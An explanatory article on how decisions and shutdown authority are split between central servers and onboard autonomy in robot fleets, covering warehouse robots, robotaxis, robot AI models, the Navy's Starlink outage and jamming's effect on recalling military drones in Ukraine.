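# Central control and onboard autonomy in robot fleets, and how each can be shut down

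## Where decisions are made in a robot fleet

A robot fleet is a group of machines that one organisation runs together, such as the carriers on a warehouse floor, a city's driverless taxis or a formation of drones. The two basic arrangements are central control, in which servers away from the robots decide what each one does, and onboard autonomy, in which each robot makes its own decisions with the computer it carries. The fleet server is the central computer system that assigns tasks, routes or permissions. A remote operator is a person who advises, directs or drives robots from a distance.

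Almost every working fleet combines central control with onboard autonomy. Some of a robot's decisions come up hundreds of times a second and others once a day, and they don't all have to be made in the same place. Calling a fleet "centrally run" is therefore unclear unless we specify which decisions we mean.

### The layers of control

The lowest layer, balance and motor control, sets how hard each motor pushes and keeps a drone level or a legged robot on its feet. A server in the same room could do this over a fast enough connection, but in practice the layer runs on the robot because a mobile network is far too slow. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and the company's US support centres. A controller that adjusts its motors 500 times a second would make about 150 adjustments while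 a signal travelled there and back.

The next layer up handles perception and movement, turning camera and radar data into a path around obstacles. In remote driving, a person does this instead. A car at 100 km/h travels about four metres in those 150 milliseconds, which is one reason many companies avoid remote driving. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck.

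Decisions within a layer can also be split between remote staff and the onboard system. Waymo's remote staff can suggest a path around an obstacle, and the onboard system can reject it. Waymo's letter to the same senator describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the remote assistant again suggested merging, and the car merged.

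Task and route assignment determines which robot fetches what and which way it goes. A server is most useful for these decisions because a good choice depends on where all the other robots are. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, describe how Kiva Systems divided the work. Kiva's robots slid under a shelf, lifted it and carried it to a worker. A central program, the Job Manager, received customer orders and chose the robot, shelf and workstation for each. A separate software agent for each robot then planned the steps of the task, the path across the floor and the motion itself. Such an agent can run on the robot or on a server, so a diagram of the software does not always show where each agent runs.

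The top layer is permission to operate, which covers whether a robot may run at all, in what area, until when, and what it may do without further approval. A server can hold the permission, the robot can store it as a boundary, or the decision can be shared between them. The driverless-vehicle company May Mobility shares it. According to its letter to Markey, when a vehicle proposes an action outside its pre-approved behaviour, a remote assistant can approve the proposal, but the onboard system then checks it again and can still reject, adjust or delay it.

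Permission can also be much looser, covering an area rather than a route. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the US Air Force's first tests of Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones that an aircraft releases from a canister. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but there were none because the drones work out their paths in the air. The planners had to get used to approving a "box" for the swarm to fly in.

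### Four fleets, layer by layer

Amazon, which bought Kiva in 2012, had deployed its one millionth robot by July 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Kiva's division of labour is still recognisable. According to Amazon, one current model, Hercules, decides how it moves and uses a camera to detect people and obstacles, while centralised planning software gives it its overall direction. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes the warehouse floor as a network of marked locations, with a central coordinator that issues the tasks. Each robot can drive forward by some number of locations, turn, load or unload, or wait.

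The DeepFleet paper describes a set of models that forecast how robots will move and how much they will delay one another, with adaptive routing and rescheduling as hoped-for uses. Amazon has also presented DeepFleet more ambitiously, as the traffic planner itself. Digital Commerce 360 quotes Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, comparing it to a traffic management system for a congested city. In the paper's test of one-minute forecasts, the model that used only data on each robot's surroundings was off by 8.7 metres on average, while two much larger models that used data on the whole floor were off by 16.1 and 25.0 metres. So even where a server does the planning, much of the information needed to forecast a robot's next minute comes from that robot's immediate surroundings.

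Onboard systems drive Waymo's cars. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. They responded to requests from the cars but did not watch any car continuously. The cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before an assistant responds. One tool goes beyond advice and lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle, to move it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had yet used this tool outside training.

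These are the company's own statements, written to Senator Markey, who was pressing the industry about its remote staff. He was not satisfied with the replies, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

Light-show drones may not coordinate with each other at all, however closely coordinated they look. Usually each drone flies a path that choreographers fixed beforehand, unaware of its neighbours except perhaps for some collision avoidance. UNIDIR is not quite consistent about the best-known case, Intel's display of 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics. The main text gives it as an example of pre-planned choreography, while a footnote says an external computer commanded each drone. In both accounts the drones decided nothing about the show, but the difference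 matters a lot to anyone who wants to stop one, because a drone with its whole path in memory can carry on without further messages.

Long-range Shahed-type attack drones, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in great numbers, are more like the light show than the robotaxi. In the basic version, the crew loads the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone steers there by satellite and inertial navigation with no link to an operator. Some newer versions carry a radio link.

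| Fleet | Balance and motor control | Perception and movement | Task and route | Permission to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots under a central planner | Robot | Robot, within the moves open to it | Fleet server assigns tasks and manages traffic | Fleet server, by issuing or withholding tasks |
| Robotaxis with remote assistance | Robot | Robot; remote staff may suggest a path | Fleet server assigns the trip; the car drives it | Company sets the service area; the car also pulls over by itself in some cases |
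| Light-show drones with a preloaded programme | Robot | Robot follows a stored path | People, before take-off | Show operator, at launch |
| Long-range drones without a link | Robot | Robot, by satellite and inertial navigation | People, before launch | Launch crew, once |

Neither central control nor onboard autonomy fully describes the two drone fleets. Each drone carries its instructions on board but makes few decisions itself. People made the important decisions before the flight, and they may have no way to change them once the drone is in the air.

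### Four ways to coordinate a group

A group of robots also has to settle who does what. The military analyst Paul Scharre set out four patterns in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, a report on swarms that the Center for a New American Security released in October 2014, as CNAS (2014) announced. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, restated them, from the most centralised to the least:

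- Central: the robots send what they know to one planner, which gives each of them its task. UNIDIR compares this to air traffic control, where all coordination runs through the control centre and the pilots fly the aircraft.
- Hierarchical: squad leaders direct a few robots each and take their own orders from a level above. Scharre cites software that researchers built for strategy games, in which squad agents handled tactics, operational agents moved the squads and a top tier chose when to attack.
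- Consensus: the robots exchange messages until they agree, by voting or by auction. They might negotiate over which of them takes which task, after which each plans its own route.
- Emergent: nobody assigns anything. Each robot reacts to the robots near it, as birds do in a flock.

According to Scharre, central and hierarchical planning reach a good-enough plan quickly but need a lot of bandwidth to carry data in and orders out. Consensus needs less bandwidth. Emergent coordination can work without direct messages, but nobody can predict exactly what the group will do.

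UNIDIR uses a different classification. Its four "control architectures" are central, hierarchical, ensemble-level and behavioural control. In ensemble-level control, an operator broadcasts one command to the whole swarm and each robot works out its own part. In behavioural control, the operator picks from a library of programmed behaviours that every robot carries. UNIDIR lists consensus and emergence separately, among the methods robots use to coordinate once they have their orders. In theory, a designer can combine any method with any architecture.

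This scheme is better for questions of shutdown because it separates how a human order reaches the robots from how the robots coordinate among themselves. A flock with no leader, for example, can still receive a broadcast. But both lists describe designs and demonstrations more than fleets in service. UNIDIR judged in 2020 that military swarms were not yet an operational reality.

### What "shutdown" can mean

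People use "shut it down" for at least four different acts, and each of them works on a different layer.

Pausing one robot stops that machine and leaves its job waiting. In Waymo's Ojai cars, a passenger can ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to pause the car. Gemini does not control the car's movement or routing (Gangwar, 2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*), so a separate system in the car has to carry out the pause. A pause need not disturb the rest of the fleet. At Kiva, the other robots kept working when one broke down.

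Withdrawing a fleet from an area changes the permission layer. The robots may keep working elsewhere, but those already inside need a way out, and every robot that might enter must receive the new boundary. For a swarm like Perdix, operators would redraw the box in which it is allowed to fly.

Robots still have things to do after their mission is cancelled. A drone has to fly home or land, a warehouse robot has to put its shelf down somewhere, and a taxi has to let its passenger out. These actions require working perception and movement, so a robot may need its onboard computer as much after the mission ends as it did before.

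Cutting power disables the bottom layer and everything that depends on it. A wheeled robot on a level floor stops, but a multirotor drone falls, and a legged robot may topple onto someone nearby. A robot's safe state is the condition it should end in when stopped, such as parked off the road for a car or landed for a drone. Cutting power sometimes prevents the robot from reaching that state.

### Deciding and stopping are separate choices

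Where a robot's decisions are made is a separate design choice from who or what has the authority to stop it. A taxi driver makes every decision about the driving but still pulls over when a police officer signals. Similarly, a robot can run entirely on its own computer and still obey a stop command sent from outside, provided that the command arrives and the designers gave it priority over the robot's other tasks.

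The rules for a fleet need to state explicitly that a stop command overrides the car's own decisions. Robotaxi companies are proud that their cars can reject remote advice, with good reason, since a tired remote assistant or an intruder could send something dangerous. But if a stop command had the same standing as a suggested path, the car could reject that too, and nobody outside the car would have authority over it.

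Conversely, a centrally run group can be hard to stop. UNIDIR describes swarms in which one robot controls the rest and, if an attack destroys it, control passes to another, perhaps the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Decisions stay central, but an opponent who shoots down the controller has to keep going until no robot capable of leading is left. A warehouse robot with no stop button can also be hard to stop. If only the fleet server can halt it, a worker standing beside it has to reach someone with access to the server, and the server must still be running.

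There is evidence that the two choices are linked in practice. UNIDIR ranks its architectures by several attributes and concludes that the more sophisticated, decentralised ones tend to give an operator less influence over the swarm's behaviour, because they are designed to need less human input during a mission. The ranking is relative, and UNIDIR devised it for the study without taking measurements. "Influence" here also includes redirecting single robots in the middle of a task, which is much harder than halting them. According to the same chapter, these architectures have a shorter lag between command and action because the operator addresses the whole swarm at once. A single broadcast command to land might therefore work well for a leaderless swarm.

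A robot that needs a fresh instruction for every move halts when the instructions stop, even if nobody planned it, but a robot that can carry on alone halts only if somebody built in a reason to. Its designers therefore have to decide who or what can stop it. Their design can allow failures to stop, where a robot keeps operating although an authorised person wants it stopped, and needless stops, where it halts although nobody wanted that and nothing required it. Giving more people and more automatic rules the power to stop a fleet tends to make failures to stop rarer and needless stops more common.

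## What the communication link carries and what fails without it

Robots exchange messages with their fleet server and remote operators over a communication link, usually Wi-Fi in a building, a mobile network on the road and a satellite network at sea. When a robot can no longer exchange these messages, engineers call its state "lost link".

Most of the data goes from the robot to the central system. The robot sends its position, battery charge and fault reports, which use very little bandwidth, and it may send camera images or live video, which use a lot. The central system sends mostly small messages, such as a task, a route, a new boundary, permission to continue, an answer to a request for help or a stop command. Software updates are large, but they can wait until the robot is charging.

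When the link fails, all of this stops at once, but the effects appear at different times. A remote driver loses sight of the road immediately. A warehouse robot finishes its assigned move and then waits for another. A car that has stored its route may be able to complete the trip, but it won't receive notice of any street that has closed since the link failed. A missing software update may not matter for weeks.

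### Delay

The scene around a car changes before a remote decision can take effect. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and a message takes 0.2 seconds to travel to the server and back. The car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres between the moment its cameras capture the scene and the moment the decision takes effect. Waymo reports a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, at which the car would cover 4.5 metres. Both figures assume that the decision takes no time. If a person needs one second to react, the car covers 18 metres instead of 3.

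Fast control stays on the robot while slow planning can be central, because three metres can decide whether a car hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb but don't affect which motorway exit it takes in ten minutes. The humanoid robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has three control layers that run at different speeds. The bottom layer keeps the robot balanced and updates 1,000 times a second. The middle layer sets targets for the joints 200 times a second. The top layer interprets instructions such as "carry the bowls to the counter" and can take much longer.

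Large AI models complicate this because they run slowly on the small computers that fit inside a robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long one decision would take with π0, a fairly small VLA with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It compares an onboard computer with a powerful data-centre chip reached over various links. The last column applies these times to the car at 15 metres a second.

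| Where the model runs | Link | Time for one decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | None | 53 ms | 0.8 m |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0.1 m |
| Nearby server | 5G | 28 ms | 0.4 m |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73 ms | 1.1 m |
| Distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms | 4.1 m |

So onboard control is not always faster. Over a good link, a powerful computer nearby can more than make up for the travel time, but this does not hold if the link is slow or the data centre is distant. The calculation gives best cases, because it leaves out congestion and dropouts. A real, carefully tuned system reached 73 to 83% of the speed that the same method predicted for it.

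Those dropouts matter because a robot has to cope with the slowest messages as well as the average ones. The cloud company Modal (2026), which runs models for the robotics laboratory Physical Intelligence, describes replacing TCP, the usual internet protocol, in this link. Under TCP, one late packet can hold up everything behind it, which is harmless on a web page but can disturb a moving arm. An onboard computer may be slower on average, but its delay does not depend on a network.

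### Bandwidth and coverage

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. It mainly limits perception and movement, the layer that needs video. Mobile networks are badly suited to this because they are designed for phones, which download more than they upload, and robots mostly upload. Jiang and colleagues assume that 4G carries 75 megabits per second down but only 19 up. In their example, uploading one set of three small camera images takes about 20 milliseconds, so the link can carry about 50 sets a second. If ten robots shared that capacity, each could send five sets a second, half the rate the paper treats as acceptable for control.

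A stop command needs only a few bytes, so a link too crowded for video may still carry it if the network doesn't queue it behind the video. Updates can need far more data. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 14 gigabytes and would take about 25 minutes to download over the same 4G link.

Coverage, meaning where the link works at all, limits the upper layers. A robot can cross a dead spot with its task and boundary in memory, because both stay valid for minutes or hours. But if someone withdraws its permission to operate while it is disconnected, the robot won't receive the message until it reconnects. A warehouse owner can avoid this problem by keeping robots within Wi-Fi range, but it is much harder to keep boats or farm machines within coverage.

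### Where the large models run now

One run of a VLA usually produces an "action chunk", a short sequence of future movements. The robot can carry out one chunk while the model prepares the next, which makes it practical to run the model off the robot. *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes chunks of 50 movements that last one second. On a mobile robot with a remote 3-billion-parameter model and a wired connection, the total delay was 139 milliseconds, of which the model accounted for 97 and the network for only 21.

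The company then added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to test how robot arms would perform with a larger model or a distant server. The tests covered six tasks, including striking a match and folding laundry. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the paper behind the post, reports that robots that paused between chunks slowed down as the delay increased. When the robots averaged overlapping chunks instead, either added delay made the arms shake enough to trigger their protective stop.

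The company's own method, real-time chunking, lost no speed with 200 milliseconds of added delay. It works out which movements the robot will already have made by the time a new chunk arrives, keeps those fixed and generates the rest to fit. The motion is smooth, but the robot is still acting on images about a third of a second old. That is acceptable when it is handling a shirt on a table, but less so when a child runs past. The paper's real-world tests did not include walking robots.

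When the link drops, the robot carries out the movements left in its current chunk and then has nothing to do. Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) call this starvation in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*. They ran ten real robot arms from one remote processor, with chunks of at most 20 movements at 30 per second, so an arm that lost its connection would run out within about two-thirds of a second. This is a fairly safe way to stop an arm bolted to a table, although the arm may be holding something.

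Sharing a processor creates a different kind of delay, because the processor works most efficiently when it handles several robots' requests together, which makes each robot wait longer. This was a bigger problem for arms picking moving bricks off a turntable than for arms sorting stationary bricks. When one arm did the turntable task and the rest did the easier one, a scheduler that predicted which robots would run out of movements to carry out raised the fleet's total output by about 18%. Sharing remained practical with network round trips of up to about 50 milliseconds, roughly the time from one US coast to the other.

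Companies already use cloud control of this kind outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service through which other companies can run its models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Most of the early applications the paper presents, in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, used models in the cloud, and some had trouble with network connectivity. According to Modal, which has an interest in the result, its cloud service adds only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay for Physical Intelligence, partly because the processors are in the same region as the robots.

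Other designs divide the work between the cloud and the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Google's first version, in which a large model in the cloud produced its output in under 160 milliseconds and a small decoder on the robot turned that output into movements. Going from a camera image to an action chunk, a short series of movements, took about 250 milliseconds, and the robot made 50 movements a second.

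Jiang and colleagues calculate that dividing a model in this way is always slower than running everything on the server, and often slower than running everything on the robot, because the two halves have to exchange bulky intermediate data. Downloading that data over 5G would alone take 258 milliseconds. They assume the robot waits for the data each time, but newer designs try to avoid the wait. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the onboard part combines the latest camera image with whatever the cloud last sent, even if that is out of date. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) alternates between occasional calls to a remote model and a very small onboard model that chooses movements by itself, so no intermediate data crosses the link.

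Low-level control stays on the robot even when the whole model runs elsewhere. The robot in *Pixel* (2026) can use a model on its own laptop or on a remote server, but in both cases the robot itself manages the queue of movements and controls its body.

### What onboard models give up

Some makers keep all the computing on the robot. Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, runs entirely on two low-power processors inside a humanoid, so it needs no network. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, while an 80-million-parameter model controls the upper body 200 times a second.

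Model size limits what a robot can run onboard. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer that makes 19 decisions a second with π0 would make only about two with a version six times larger. A version with 81 billion parameters would not fit in the onboard computer's memory, while the data-centre chip could still run it almost ten times a second.

*VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed 18 open models on two onboard computers and found that parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in delay. The number of repeated steps a model needs to generate its movements mattered more, so engineers may be able to speed up an onboard model without shrinking it.

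Onboard computing also uses the robot's battery. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which onboard computing cut operating time by up to about 45%. In the paper's own comparison, a server near the robots responded up to three times faster over Wi-Fi than the onboard computer. A factory with good Wi-Fi therefore has strong reasons to run the models on a server instead of on its robots, even if this makes the robots less independent.

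Google offers both arrangements, which allows a rough comparison of ability. In Parada (2025), *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, the main model succeeded on 80% of attempts at newly taught tasks and the onboard version on about 68%. In tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and movements, the main model scored between 60 and 75% and the onboard version between about 52 and 74%. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* describes the two as performing similarly on generalisation and following instructions, which is accurate for some of the tests but overstates the onboard version's performance on others.

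*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the current generation of models, which dates from July 2026. The main model can control a whole humanoid, and an onboard model is intended for places without a network. On one two-armed robot that was new to it, the onboard model succeeded 76% of the time, against 33% for its predecessor. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the onboard model is competitive with larger models on familiar tasks but remains limited on unfamiliar ones and on robots with many joints. A robot that repeats a known job therefore loses little performance by working without the network, while a household robot that must deal with whatever it finds loses more.

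Google's third model plans tasks by breaking a job into steps and assigning each one to a VLA or to the robot's existing software (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Developers reach it over the internet, and a planner can tolerate network delay better than a motor controller can. In tests, the model also halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. If the link fails, the robot loses that protection and needs another way to detect people. Google DeepMind recommends adding low-level controllers and safety hardware to its onboard model.

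### The Navy's boats

The US Navy ran into several of these limits in 2025 while testing unmanned boats off California. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters report on the tests, draws on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The boats relied on Starlink, SpaceX's network of nearly 10,000 internet satellites.

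In April 2025, the Navy tested several boats and flying drones together, and controlling them all took more data than Starlink could reliably carry. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also attributed the problems to radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Connections were intermittent in further tests that summer, and the cause was not immediately clear.

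In August, a worldwide Starlink outage affected millions of users and left two dozen of the Navy's boats adrift for almost an hour. A one-knot current would carry a boat nearly two kilometres in that time.

When the link failed, the boats stopped receiving orders and their operators could no longer intervene. If one had been drifting towards a ship, nobody could have steered it away over Starlink. Jeans does not explain whether the boats stopped because their designers had planned for a lost link or because they had no further instructions. With onboard autonomy and a complete stored mission, they might have carried on without new orders, but their operators still could not have called them back.

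Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage disrupting a military operation. Starlink is cheap, anyone can buy it, and it works almost everywhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, pointed out that without Starlink the US government would have no global communications network in low Earth orbit. At sea, the realistic alternative may often be a much slower connection or none.

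Clark's argument is a convincing reason to use Starlink, but a less convincing reason to depend on it alone. Having thousands of satellites protects the network if a few are lost, but it did not help when the whole service failed. A second link from another supplier, even one too slow for video, could still have carried an order to stop or return. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Reuters that the department uses multiple resilient systems, but in August none of them kept these boats working. An hour adrift is tolerable in a test, but it could be much more serious for armed boats, or if the link failed because an enemy was jamming it or the supplier had switched it off.

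## How jamming affects control and recall

Jamming covers a radio signal with stronger noise so that the receiver cannot make it out. The Starlink outage that left the Navy's boats adrift ended within an hour, but a jammer can keep transmitting for as long as its crew wants. Armies also tend to put jammers near what they want to protect. An attack drone is therefore most likely to lose contact close to its target, where its operator may have the strongest reason to call it back.

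A remotely flown drone can depend on three kinds of radio signal, and losing each one has a different effect. Without the drone's video, a pilot can't steer, though a command to land might still get through. Without the command signal, the pilot may be able to watch the drone but not control it. Without satellite navigation, a pilot can still fly by sight, but a drone that flies itself to a set of coordinates may drift off course.

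### The ratio of jammer to signal

What matters is how strong the jammer's signal (J) is at the receiver compared with the operator's signal (S). In free space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance it travels. For the command signal, where the drone is the receiver, this gives:

J/S = (jammer power × gain) / (operator power × gain) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

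Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its power towards the drone, and both distances are measured to the drone. Suppose the operator and jammer have equal power and gain, and the drone is 4 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer. At the drone, the jammer's signal is then (4/1)² = 16 times as strong as the operator's. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 16 is about 12 decibels.

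The ratio of the jammer's signal to the operator's changes a lot during a flight. If the operator and the jammer are 5 km apart and the drone flies straight from one to the other, the operator's signal is 16 times as strong as the jammer's after 1 km. The two are equal halfway, and after 4 km the jammer's signal is 16 times as strong as the operator's. The ratio grows 256-fold over those 3 km, even though both transmitters' power stays constant. A stop command that works near the launch site may therefore fail near the target.

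The formula leaves out hills, buildings and badly pointed antennas. A ratio of 16 does not always break a link, because some radios spread their signal over many frequencies and can recover it from much stronger noise. Video is harder to protect because it carries far more data. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, calls video an acute weakness for both sides in Ukraine. The most common attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera.

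### False satellite positions

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very faint at ground level and easy to drown out. An opponent can also transmit imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, which is called spoofing. Software can detect that a jammed receiver has no position and switch to a backup. Successful spoofing is harder to detect because the false position looks plausible, and the drone may follow the wrong path without registering a fault.

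The usual backup for jammed satellite navigation is inertial navigation, which works out the drone's position from its starting point and every acceleration and turn since. Small errors add up over a long flight. A drone whose heading is wrong by one degree will be 14 km off course after 800 km.

### How many drones jamming stops

There doesn't seem to be an independent count of the drones that jamming brings down. Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 either come from the units doing the jamming or include losses from every cause:

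- Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, put the share of Ukrainian FPV drones that fail to reach their targets at 60 to 80%. That includes pilot error and technical faults as well as jamming.
- Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), reported that it suppresses "up to" 95% of enemy drones electronically. This is a best case, and the corps published it on the day Ukraine honours its electronic warfare specialists.
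- Another Ukrainian unit, the 413th Regiment, reported suppressing 696 Russian drones in 19 days, of which 646 were FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. That is about 37 a day, but it can't be turned into a loss rate without knowing how many drones got through.
- For Ukraine's long-range drones, RUSI's researchers relied on Ukrainian officers, who told them that about 10 out of 100 to 150 typically reach a well-defended target. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives this figure, which covers missiles and all other defences as well as jamming.

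An older figure comes closest to a rate for jamming alone. In late 2024, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, said electronic warfare had caused the loss of 45% of Russia's long-range drones over two months, as Ukrinform reported in *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. For small drones, Watling and Reynolds' range is probably the most useful because they were neither flying the drones nor jamming them, but it gives only an upper limit on how many drones jamming stops.

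### Resistant radios

Both armies have responded with radios that are harder to jam. Many small drones hop rapidly between frequencies, and Schwennesen judges that interference with the command signal has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet. Schwennesen also describes Russian jammers as much better at producing broad noise than at deceiving such radios with false signals. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, describes a cat-and-mouse game over frequencies, in which the advantage keeps shifting.

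Russia has also used satellite links and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian forces fitted Starlink terminals to large numbers of cheap drones in January 2026. This let pilots steer the drones in real time and hit vehicles up to 100 km behind the front, until SpaceX blocked Russian use of Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February.

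A human can recall a drone that has a jam-resistant radio for as long as the radio link works. Cutting the link takes more noise than it would with an ordinary radio, but enough noise will still cut it.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable as thin as fishing line behind it. The cable carries the pilot's commands out and the video back as pulses of light, so there is no radio link to jam, as Forces News explains. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about 20%.

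Of the responses to jamming, controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable preserves human control best. The pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, however heavily the enemy jams. Most of these drones are one-way weapons, so calling one back may mean flying it into an empty field rather than returning it to base. The cable can also keep a person in contact with the drone during a long wait. Russian forces leave some fibre-optic drones lying beside Ukrainian supply routes until a target comes along.

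If the control cable snaps, the pilot loses the drone as completely as if someone had jammed it. The length of the spool also limits the drone's range. The Ukrainian manufacturer Ptashka has shown what it claimed was a 50 km spool, but no cable will reach a refinery 800 km away.

### Onboard guidance

Pilots still fly drones with onboard guidance manually, by radio, for most of the way, according to Valle (2026) in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"). The pilot then selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the last stretch by itself. The AI model has to run on the drone because jamming would cut the link to a distant data centre as well as the link to the pilot.

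*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in March 2025, gives the best-known estimate of the effect, which is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS did not measure this itself. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target.

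CSIS describes the improvement in success rate as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8 times. The ranges are consistent with its finding that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. On average, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit at a 10–20% success rate and fewer than one and a half at 70–80%.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. The two estimates differ only for drones without guidance. Watling and Reynolds' failure rate implies that 20–40% of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets, which falls between those two estimates. Results without guidance vary with the pilot and the local jamming, so both estimates could be right for different units. Onboard guidance clearly helps a lot, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise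 as "four times better".

According to CSIS, operators can override a drone's autonomous functions, but a command to override them or call the drone back has to travel over the radio link. Autonomous guidance is most useful when that link is failing, which is also when such a command is least likely to arrive. The period without control can be short, though. CSIS gives an average lock-on distance of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second would cover 1 km in 40 seconds.

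Russian guidance looked similar until recently. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described both sides as adding limited AI functions to their drones as a step toward more complete AI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) cites an operator of the Lancet attack drone who could switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated Lancet strike thought a person had steered the drone all the way. CSIS also found no confirmed use of Russian swarms.

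The situation has changed since April. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator.

### Swarmer

Software from Swarmer, a US-based company, lets Ukrainian drones make more decisions themselves. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a three-person crew of an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets a zone in which the drones look for enemy positions. A reconnaissance drone sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator orders the strikes. The drones then decide which attacks first and when, based on their distance from the target, battery charge and remaining bombs. One unit had used the software more than 100 times.

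A typical swarm mission still uses only three drones, although the software is designed to manage up to 690 and the company had tested it with up to 25. Two of the three are bombers that can carry as many as 25 small bombs each.

The designers kept radio contact to a minimum so that the enemy has little to jam. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so an order to abort a mission has to wait for the next transmission. An operator who decides to abort just after one transmission has to wait almost a minute, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers nearly 900 metres. If jamming blocks the next transmission, the wait grows to almost two minutes. Meanwhile, the drones keep attacking until their software registers that the target is destroyed.

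People still choose the targets and can stop the attack, but their control is intermittent. Swarmer's arrangement also shows that armies may give up contact before jamming starts, because they expect it and design for it.

### Why jamming makes recall harder

Jamming stops drones that need a link, so armies build drones that can finish an attack without one. But such a drone will also finish the attack if its operator changes their mind and cannot reach it. Heavier jamming makes it more likely that nobody can call back the drones still flying.

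Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia for its June 2025 raid on Russian bombers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* recounts that, according to agents of Ukraine's security service, when drones lost contact with their pilots, AI took over the flight plans and the drones detonated at their targets. The designers chose to have the drones carry on rather than land after losing contact, which is understandable for a raid of this kind.

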